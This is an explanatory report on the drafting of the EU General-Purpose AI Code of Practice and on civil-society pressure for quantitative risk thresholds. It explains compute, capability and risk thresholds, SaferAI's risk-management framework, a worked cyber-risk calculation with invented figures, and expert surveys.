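# Civil-society pressure for quantitative risk thresholds in the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

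## The EU Code of Practice and how it was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models (large models that can do many different kinds of task) and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it at the request of the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. It gives these companies one way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Code has three chapters, available on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the handful of providers whose models are advanced enough for the Act to treat them as a possible source of large-scale harm.

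The Act does not specify how much risk from such a model is too much. While the experts were drafting that chapter, advocacy groups pressed them to set a limit, and some wanted it expressed as a number.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act calls the harm in question "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) ties to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

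Under Article 51, a model falls into the category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria such as capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Act presumes high impact capabilities once the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the usual threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at 10^23, a hundred times lower. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*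 (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a provider above the higher threshold can still contest the label by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk.

The Act's numerical threshold determines who has to follow the rules, but it does not limit the harm that a provider may risk. Nor does the Act treat a model trained with 10^26 operations as ten times as dangerous as one trained with 10^25.

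Providers in the category have four duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, and they must keep the model adequately secure against cyberattack. The argument about numerical thresholds concerns the duty to assess and mitigate. Article 55 does not specify, in figures or in words, when a provider has mitigated enough.

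Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A tiny yearly chance of a disaster that kills thousands is a risk in this sense, and so is an even chance of a short service outage. Under Article 56, which covers codes of practice, a code's measures for managing systemic risk should take both severity and probability into consideration. This gives some support to the case for numerical limits, since a probability can be expressed as a number. The support is limited, because a provider can consider probability and severity together without quantifying them, for example by describing a risk as "very unlikely but catastrophic".

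### A code instead of a standard

EU product law normally fills gaps like this with harmonised standards, detailed technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli explains that lawmakers took another route because AI safety was a young field, few companies had the expertise, and the duties were to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force. Standards take much longer to write. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate", for use until standards are ready. A code must state its objectives and contain commitments or measures, with "key performance indicators as appropriate". If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

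A provider that signs the Code can cite its adherence to demonstrate compliance. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it also mentions "increased trust". Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties, but they must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests that they carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code, and it warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. In practice, the Code is therefore a standard of comparison even for companies that refuse to sign it, which probably helps explain why so many groups thought a voluntary text was worth fighting over.

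A company that signs the Code may withdraw at any time, and a revised Code applies only to those who sign the revision. A company can also leave out chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties those chapters cover. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

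Adherence also does not settle whether a provider has obeyed the law. Under Article 55, a company that complies with a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers. The Act attaches no such presumption to a code. In the preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act", and the final text keeps that reservation. The same preamble adds that a missing measure in the Code does not release a provider from its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a signatory could in principle follow every measure and still fall short of Article 55. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the article.

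The Code gained official standing on 1 August 2025, when the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that it was adequate. At that time, Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, removed that option. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

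The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The drafters, and how to reach them

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting a code written but does not specify who should write it. According to Caroli, the Office first leaned towards a closed process and changed course under public and political pressure. It called for participants on 30 July 2024 and appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs from outside the Office to lead the work, selecting them for expertise and for independence, including the absence of financial interests. Everyone eligible who answered the call joined a body called the Plenary. Nearly 1,000 people attended its first online meeting, as the Commission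 reported in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission later said that more than 1,400 participants took part in the whole process.

The Plenary split into four working groups, and participants could ask to join more than one. Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the rules for models with systemic risk:

- Working Group 2 dealt with identifying and assessing risks. Its chair was Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna.
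- Working Group 3 dealt with technical mitigation, under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- Working Group 4 dealt with governance, meaning how a company organises its own risk management. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired it.

Their work became the single Safety and Security chapter. A rule on how much risk is acceptable involves both measuring risk and acting on it, so a group with views on such a rule had reason to follow more than one of these strands.

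The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text without a vote and did not need a majority or consensus among the participants, so a civil-society organisation could influence the wording only by persuading them. It could answer the open consultation before the first draft, send written comments through a dedicated platform or survey after each of the three drafts, and speak in the working-group meetings. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes these meetings as sessions in which participants gave verbal feedback, put questions to the chairs and answered the chairs' questions in interactive polls. The chairs were also free to meet privately with groups that asked. They presented their work to the AI Board and to a working group of the European Parliament, which gave outsiders a less direct route through national governments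 and sympathetic legislators.

Some organisations also argued in public. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in Working Groups 1, 2 and 4, published a summary of the comments it filed on the third draft. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns on copyright and the public domain, did the same with its response.

The AI Office also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, which began on 23 October 2024 and continued in every drafting round. The European Commission justified this on *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from the drafting period, by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code. The wording of Article 56 also suggests a larger role for providers. The AI Office may invite them "to participate in the drawing-up", while civil society, academia and others "may support the process".

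The workshops' effect on the outcome is hard to judge. Caroli put the model providers at 4 percent of the Plenary, other industry at 21 percent, and academics and individual experts at more than two thirds. If those categories don't overlap, everyone else, including civil-society organisations, made up at most about a twelfth. She inferred from the providers' small share of such a large gathering that the frank exchanges would happen in their workshops and that the rest might matter less. This was a forecast, written in November 2024, just after the first draft. The AI Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with the whole Plenary. The chairs also announced in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that they planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models, but this was in March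 2025, after the last round of comments had begun.

| Date | Step | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and open consultation | 427, by 18 September 2024 |
| 30 September 2024 | First meeting of the Plenary | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354, by 28 November 2024 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336, by 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Due by 30 March 2025 |
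| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |

The three counts total 1,117. The Commission's total for the whole process is more than 1,600 written submissions. If both figures count the same things, about 500 would have been on the third draft, making it the busiest round. These figures measure only volume, and a trade association's submission counts the same as a charity's.

The schedule was tight for small organisations. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft, under four weeks over Christmas and New Year for the second, and 19 days for the third. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished code, which the drafters missed by almost ten weeks. The third draft was the last one open to consultation, as COMMUNIA noted in April, so most participants saw the changes made between March and July only in the finished text.

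## What a quantitative risk threshold is

A quantitative risk threshold is a limit on risk stated as a number. For example, a company might promise that its model will add no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a cyberattack causing over EUR 1 billion of damage. This limit combines a severity of harm, a probability and a period of time. If the company estimates that the risk is higher, it has to add safeguards, delay the release or stop.

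Such limits are common in older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Markus Anderljung, one of the paper's co-authors, later became a vice-chair of Working Group 4, so at least one of the people who wrote the Code was familiar with the idea.

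A risk threshold can limit expected harm, which is severity multiplied by probability, or it can set separate probability limits for different severities. Expected harm is the average loss per year over a very long run. A 1% yearly chance of losing EUR 500 million and a 0.001% yearly chance of losing EUR 500 billion both come to EUR 5 million a year, so a regulator that worries more about the larger loss needs separate limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators seem to set separate limits far more often than they use a single value, at least for deaths.

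### Compute, capabilities, benchmarks and words

People use the term "risk threshold" loosely. *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations think tank's recommendations for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, applies it to certain dangerous capabilities combined with an upper limit on training computation. The think tank hoped that experts would later turn these into numbers. In 2023, OpenAI used the term for levels that Koessler and colleagues reclassified as capability thresholds because the company had defined them by what a model can do.

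A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The AI Act sets one at 10^25, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Neither figure is a limit on harm. Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

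A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" for cyber risk if, for example, it can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. An evaluator can test for that without knowing how many criminals would try to use the model, how many of them OpenAI would catch, or how much each victim would lose. All of those affect the risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that thresholds of this kind mostly capture the possibility of harm. A company that relies on them then finds it harder to justify how strong its safeguards are, since it has not tied them to any particular accident or attack. (Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of Working Group 2.)

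Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are not always clearly distinct. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a cyber level for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because this wording refers to harm, it is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's, although it does not quantify "severe". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and concludes that the same model could meet OpenAI's condition without yet meeting Google DeepMind's.

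A benchmark score measures a model's capability, such as the share of hacking exercises it solves in Cybench. A score of 60% becomes a capability threshold when a company commits to doing something once a model reaches it. The score still doesn't measure risk, because capabilities are only the source of risk, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) put it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A leading model completed 55% of Cybench in late 2025, and by July 2026 the top result was about 93%. Anterola and colleagues left Cybench out of their proposed thresholds because it no longer distinguished between strong models.

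A qualitative risk level describes risk in words, as in Koessler and colleagues' example, "Only proceed if risk is deemed low." They call a limit semi-quantitative if it is a band, such as 1–5%. Much of the language in company frameworks is vaguer than that. For example, companies use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the phrase too imprecise to enforce consistently.

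A company's safety policy can contain numbers without setting a quantitative risk threshold. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no probability for such harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gave OpenAI 10% on this point because the definition helps classify capabilities but does not set a risk tolerance.

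### Measurable, quantitative, and a limit on risk

Three properties of rules are easily confused. A rule is measurable if someone can check by test or observation whether a model meets it. It is quantitative if it uses a number to set its threshold. It limits risk if it restricts harm, taking both likelihood and severity into account. The rules below are invented, except for the AI Act's.

| Rule | Measurable? | Quantitative? | Limits risk? |
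|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties apply above 10^25 training operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra safeguards apply once the model completes a simulated break-in without help | Yes | No | No |
| The company releases the model only if the risk is low | No | No | Yes |
| The model adds at most one chance in a million per year of a pandemic | No | Yes | Yes |

The simulated break-in rule is measurable because testers can watch whether the model succeeds, but it has no numerical cut-off and does not depend on whether anyone would ever carry out such an attack. The pandemic rule has a numerical cut-off, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-million yearly chance. The company would have to estimate it from a chain of other quantities, and two careful teams might get very different answers.

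The Safety and Security chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to ensuring that the systemic risks from their models are "acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit on risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the levels against which providers compare their models must still be measurable. Groups that asked for "measurable thresholds" were therefore asking for something different from groups that asked for a maximum probability of catastrophe.

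### The SaferAI framework

If nobody can observe the risk directly, a numerical limit must be linked to things a company can observe. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposed a way to link them in February 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) borrowed the general approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

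The company first identifies risks from the literature and from open-ended testing, in which people look for dangers nobody has listed yet. For the most serious risks, it builds risk models, which break the path from an AI model's capability to real harm into separate steps. In a cyberattack, one step might be a criminal group using the AI model to find a weakness in a victim's software.

The next element is the risk tolerance, the level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time, with numbers for both. They accept that severity is often hard to quantify at present, so they also allow a tolerance that describes a harmful scenario in words and puts a number only on its probability. Their example is a maximum 10% chance per year that someone damages critical infrastructure with the help of a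 large language model. This is still a quantitative threshold, but a looser one, since "damage" could cover anything from a broken substation to a national blackout.

In principle, they argue, regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, companies should set their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. The alternative in their view is an unstated tolerance, because a company that releases a model behind a particular set of safeguards has accepted some level of risk whether or not it has written the level down. (xAI has since published some numerical limits.)

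The company then translates the tolerance into two kinds of signal that it can check:

- **Key risk indicators** are signals of danger. The main one is the model's capability, measured for example by a benchmark, but the company should also follow outside signs such as growing use of language models in cybercrime.
- **Key control indicators** are signals that safeguards work. They might be the number of times per month that users get round the model's restrictions, or the level of protection against theft of the model.

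The indicators are paired by an "if-then" rule. If the danger signal reaches a certain level, the control signal must reach a matching one, with higher danger requiring stronger controls. Any two of tolerance, danger and control determine the third. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench must protect it at security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. A company that can't reach the required level of control must pause development until it can.

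The framework relies on the risk model and on experts to set the trigger at 60% rather than 40% or 80%. For example, a company could ask a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to master to raise by 10 percentage points a crime group's chance of getting malicious software into a large listed company. It could then build a benchmark from the tasks the panel chose. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a score on this benchmark would have a known relationship to harm.

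Campos and colleagues also compare the risk tolerance to a budget. A company that accepts more cyber risk to improve its model's coding ability can accept less risk of other kinds. Most of the risk management work can happen before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to rush it. The framework also makes a named manager responsible for each risk, with oversight by the board and independent auditors.

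Koessler and colleagues would call this an indirect use of a risk threshold. The company uses the numerical limit to help set the capability threshold, and staff then check models against that threshold. In a direct use, the company estimates each new model's risk and compares the estimate with the numerical limit.

The missing piece in February 2025 was the estimating. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk below the tolerance. In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for producing the estimates, in which Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

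1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider danger.
2. Model each one as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these values for a world without AI assistance.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each score would change the values.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times over.

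The result is a spread of possible yearly damage, which a company or a regulator can compare with a limit.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year each make one attempt at a cyberattack that would cause over EUR 1 billion of damage. Without AI, each has a 0.01% chance of success. Releasing a new model without safeguards would raise that to 0.03%. The company has promised that the model will add no more than 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years.

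The added risk is the number of groups multiplied by the increase in each group's chance:

200 × (0.0003 − 0.0001) = 0.04 expected attacks a year

This is one extra attack every 25 years on average, and it is 40 times the limit. If safeguards remove a share *R* of the added risk, what remains is 0.04 × (1 − *R*). For that to be no more than 0.001,

*R* = 1 − 0.001 / 0.04 = 0.975

so the safeguards must remove 97.5% of the added risk.

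Each group that gets the model's full help adds 0.0002 expected attacks, so five of them use up the allowance. The company must keep the other 195 from getting any useful help. In SaferAI's terms, the model's test score is the key risk indicator, and the share of groups that get past the safeguards is the key control indicator.

The more a model raises the chance of an attack, the larger the share of the added risk its safeguards must remove. If an earlier, weaker model raised each group's chance only to 0.015%, it would add 0.01 attacks a year, and safeguards that removed 90% of them would be enough. A stronger successor that raised the chance to 0.05% would add 0.08 attacks a year, and its safeguards would have to remove 98.75%. A company could write these requirements down in advance as three if-then rules, one for each level of capability.

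A published estimate is similar. Anterola and colleagues modelled the cyber harm from the most advanced models of mid-2026, using the expected number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage per attack. They calculated that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access by about 98.5% compared with an openly available service. They describe the figure as a target for auditors to test against, since they set many of the inputs themselves for illustration.

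### What a tenfold error does

Every input in the worked example is uncertain. Criminal groups do not publish their numbers, their failed attempts or their costs, and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 1, while a quantity has no upper limit.

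The same study also put the questions to a language model playing the part of five different experts. Its estimates of the increase in total risk were lower than the human ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold error is therefore a reasonable thing to test for. This is what it does to the invented example:

| True situation | Added attacks a year | Safeguards must remove | Risk left if they remove 97.5% |
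|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.04 | 97.5% | 0.001 |
| 2,000 groups instead of 200 | 0.4 | 99.75% | 0.01 |
| 20 groups instead of 200 | 0.004 | 75% | 0.0001 |
| Chance with the model is 0.3%, not 0.03% | 0.58 | 99.8% | 0.0145 |
| Chance without the model is 0.001%, not 0.01% | 0.058 | 98.3% | 0.0015 |

Moving from 97.5% to 99.75% cuts the share of groups that get through tenfold, from one in 40 to one in 400. If the company has built safeguards for the original estimate and there are really 2,000 groups, the risk is ten times its limit without the company knowing it. If the estimate was instead ten times too high, stopping three groups in four would have been enough, and the company has spent heavily on unnecessary controls and perhaps turned away honest users. If the added risk were a hundred times smaller than estimated, the model would meet the limit with no safeguards at all.

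Some inputs also affect the result more than others. A tenfold error in each group's estimated chance of success with the model raises the calculated added risk more than fourteenfold, because the baseline the company subtracts stays the same. A tenfold error in the estimated chance of success without the model hardly changes the result.

A company can also misjudge how well its safeguards work. If it believes 2.5% of groups get through when the true figure is 25%, its risk will be ten times its limit even if every other estimate is right. Anterola and colleagues point out that to check this figure, auditors would need data on how often users defeat the model's restrictions, evade monitoring or take over other people's accounts.

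The effect of an error in estimating damage depends on how the limit is written. In this example, the limit covers only attacks that cost over EUR 1 billion. If the typical attack costs a tenth of what the company assumed, most attacks may fall below that amount and no longer count, although the victims still lose a great deal. Under a limit on expected damage, the same correction would reduce the estimate to a tenth of its original value.

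The limit in the example works only as a limit on added risk. Even without the model, the 200 groups are expected to carry out 0.02 attacks a year, 20 times the company's limit, so a limit on all such attacks would have been exceeded before the release. Someone therefore has to decide what baseline the risk is added to, and that decision is not a matter of measurement. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

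If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can rise steadily even though every model stays within the threshold. Ten successive models could each add 0.001 attacks a year to a world that already contains their predecessors, for a combined increase of 0.01. Ten companies releasing one model each could produce the same increase in a single year. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, so all ten models would count against one limit. A limit that each company sets for its own model would not account for their combined risk.

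## What advocacy groups asked the drafters for

Much of what participants told the chairs about risk thresholds is not public. The Greek digital-rights organisation Homo Digitalis (2024) published its contribution to the first consultation. On the consultation form, the AI Office promised a summary of aggregated data with no direct quotations. Participants gave later comments in surveys and working-group meetings. Outsiders therefore know a group's position mainly if the group published it, and a group that published nothing about thresholds may still have argued for them in a meeting.

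Advocacy groups' published comments on the Code are mostly about outside evaluation, transparency and fundamental rights. SaferAI made a detailed case for numerical limits, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) called for common international thresholds, but neither wrote its proposal as a comment on the Code.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, took part in drafting the Code. It had already lobbied on the AI Act. In July 2023, during the final negotiations on the law, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, asked that every provider of a general-purpose system have its quality management and technical documentation examined by a notified body, an outside organisation that EU countries authorise to inspect products. The national governments' version of the law would have left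 this check to the provider. Brakel and Uuk argued that trusting companies "to self-police will not sufficiently protect health, safety, and fundamental rights".

They also wanted providers to find out who was building on their models and why, and to restrict access if they discovered a risk. A new AI Office would coordinate enforcement and consult civil society about planned releases. None of their five main recommendations limits how much risk a provider may accept. They cited aviation, where regulators use numerical limits, but did so to point out that strict regulation had accompanied an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic kept growing.

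At the end of the drafting, FLI publicly defended the rules against industry criticism. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered two industry letters, one from 46 chief executives who asked for a two-year pause and one from 33 startup founders and investors who called the Code "incomplete". Risto Uuk is FLI's head of EU policy and research, and Laura Caroli is the CSIS analyst who had described the drafting process the previous November. They replied that the duties came from the Act, that companies had known the starting date since June 2024, and that only a handful of providers faced the strictest rules.

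They also complained that the experts had already "substantially weakened" the Code and that civil society had not had workshops like those for model providers. They did not mention any risk threshold. The omission is weak evidence about what FLI wanted earlier, because the article appeared a week after participants had seen an overview of the final text and hours before the Commission published it. FLI may well have gone further in its written comments or in meetings.

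### The expert survey

FLI's most direct published contribution on thresholds was a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which appeared on 14 November 2024, the same day as the first draft of the Code. Three of the six authors worked at FLI. Another, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, became involved in the Code, although the authors say the study began earlier and was unconnected to that work.

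They started with a literature review and a list of 37 measures that a provider could take against systemic risk. They had fifteen people rate these before a workshop in California in June 2024, then cut the list to 27. In August they approached 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seventy-six completed the survey and another 29 stopped partway through.

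Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks:

- disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

They could also mark a measure as "not feasible", and they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. They were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions are generous for any measure, especially one that would require a company to stop work on a valuable product.

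The measure closest to a risk threshold had the name "intolerable risk thresholds". A third party, such as a regulator or standards body, would set red lines for a model's risk or capabilities. Companies would have to prepare to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one. Between 51% and 78% of respondents agreed that this would work, depending on the risk, and more than 40% included it in their ten. It was one of eight measures that the authors recommended as priorities:

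| Measure | Agreement, from the lowest-rated risk to the highest |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Third-party audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Governance structures focused on risk | 59–79% |
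| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51–78% |

Thresholds were near the bottom of the list, and the written comments suggest why. Several experts thought thresholds would help most with weapons and infrastructure, and would be hard to define for bias or effects on democracy. Multiple experts doubted that a company would stop while its competitors continued. Individual respondents worried about box-ticking and about models that anyone can download. Supporters tended to stress legally defined red lines and outside evaluation.

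Uuk and colleagues also reported that 97% of respondents considered thresholds technically feasible. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figure counts everyone who did not mark the measure as "not feasible", and only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on the feasibility of any measure. About two people marked thresholds as not feasible. Uuk and colleagues left the definition of intolerable thresholds to future research.

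The sample also leaned towards people who were likely to favour regulation. People from industry made up 17.2% of the experts invited but 7.9% (six people) of those who replied. Non-profit staff made up 39.5% of respondents, and AI safety was the most common field of expertise. Only a quarter of respondents lived in the EU. The paper warns that agreeing that a measure would reduce risk is not the same as supporting its adoption.

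The wording of the measure matters more than any of this for the argument about numbers. The measure covered red lines for both risk and capabilities, so a respondent who agreed may have been thinking of a ban on models that can design a pathogen, with no probability attached. We therefore can't determine from the survey how many respondents wanted a number. The measure also specified that a third party would set the line, but the survey did not ask respondents to compare this with a line that each company sets for itself.

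Two of the other measures resemble ones in the later debate. Respondents rated risk assessment before deployment much more highly than thresholds. The assessment would inform the decision whether to release a model but, as described, did not require a numerical estimate. "Sharing safety cases" meant telling a regulator how the company had made its high-stakes decisions, much as signatories now do in a Model Report. Respondents rated this measure relatively low, and 7% thought it infeasible.

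*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a larger study, addressed thresholds directly. Between August and October 2024, 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements, alongside a public consultation. The respondents did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone and favoured several types of threshold, including estimates of probability and severity. This comes closer to support for quantitative limits than anything in the FLI survey, but the results appeared in August 2025, a month after the Code.

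### The groups closest to asking for a number

SaferAI's framework contains the strongest version of the demand, which is that regulators should set a numerical risk tolerance and companies should set their own until then. It was published early enough to influence the drafters, but it was a research paper on risk management across the industry and contained no proposed wording for the Code.

SaferAI's founder later put more weight on a less ambitious requirement, the duty to estimate risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk he gave a month after the final text came out, he called it "a pretty big deal" (Campos, 2025). He was content to start with orders of magnitude or intervals. For example, a company might estimate a 1 to 10% chance that, with particular safeguards in place, someone will misuse its model to kill more than a thousand people. He suspected that some companies already made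 such estimates but kept them private because of how they would look, and he wanted at least governments to see them.

Campos wanted companies to set a capability threshold by naming in advance the result at which they would stop, such as 70% on a particular test. He cares a lot about numerical risk management, yet he evidently saw real value in rough estimates and measurable triggers even without a number from the regulator. He could still want the full framework in the long run. He spoke after the drafting was over, so the talk is evidence of what he valued, not of what SaferAI had asked for.

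CFG addressed its recommendations, written by Bengüsu Özcan, to the governments preparing for the Paris AI summit rather than to the drafters, who were working in parallel. It proposed that governments first agree that advanced AI needs standard international risk thresholds. They would then adopt interim qualitative thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological synthesis, self-replicating and improving a model's own code, and revise them as the science improved. Özcan pointed out that radiology and food safety already use expert consensus to set interim limits where data are scarce.

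CFG hoped to add numbers "where possible", in the form of "quantitative benchmarks". This term could mean a maximum probability of harm or just a score on a test. CFG was firmer in proposing that every country use the same thresholds. The equivalent in the Code would have been a common scale for all providers, with or without numbers.

A professional society made a much milder request directly to the Commission. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), dated the day before comments on the first draft were due, asked for guidance that considers both the probability of a risk and the impact of its outcome. The AI Act already defines risk in those terms, so this came close to asking the drafters to apply the Act's own definition.

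In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, the drafters noted that some of the key performance indicators were quantitative and others "more qualitative", and they strongly encouraged comments. A performance indicator shows whether a company is carrying out a measure. It could be the share of staff who have had safety training, and it need not define acceptable harm. Still, participants who wanted more numbers in the text had an obvious chance to ask for them in January 2025.

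The table sorts the published positions by strength:

| Demand | Closest published position | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A number set by a regulator | SaferAI's framework, as the ideal | Research paper during the drafting |
| A number set by each provider | SaferAI's framework, until regulators act | Research paper during the drafting |
| A common scale for all providers | CFG, starting with qualitative thresholds | Recommendations to governments |
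| A duty to estimate risk numerically | Campos, accepting broad ranges | Talk after the final text |
| Attention to probability and impact | ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee | Comment to the Commission |

Only the weakest demand in the table appeared in a published comment to the Commission. The red lines in the FLI survey do not fit neatly into any row, because they specify who sets the limit but not whether it is a number.

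In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, urged the Commission to resist the companies. They reminded it that it could approve the Code, "potentially in a more rigorous version", without the companies' signatures. They did not say what the stricter version should contain, or whether it should include quantitative risk thresholds.

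In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre policy brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) thank experts from the think tank Pour Demain and from FLI for their contributions. The brief's technical requests for the next revision include sharing interim Model Reports with the AI Office before release and restoring whistleblower protections, but not a numerical limit. These are Torchio and Goodger's own positions, so they don't establish what Pour Demain told the drafters.

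### Outside evaluation as common ground

External assessment was another priority for groups worried about catastrophic risk, and their position on it is easier to document. Under the second draft, providers would use external assessors before release only in residual cases, which the drafters set out in a decision tree. According to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, industry representatives had called compulsory outside assessment burdensome and unfeasible, and argued that it went beyond the Act. "Long-termist" organisations, which give great weight to humanity's long-term future, still wanted it to be mandatory, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

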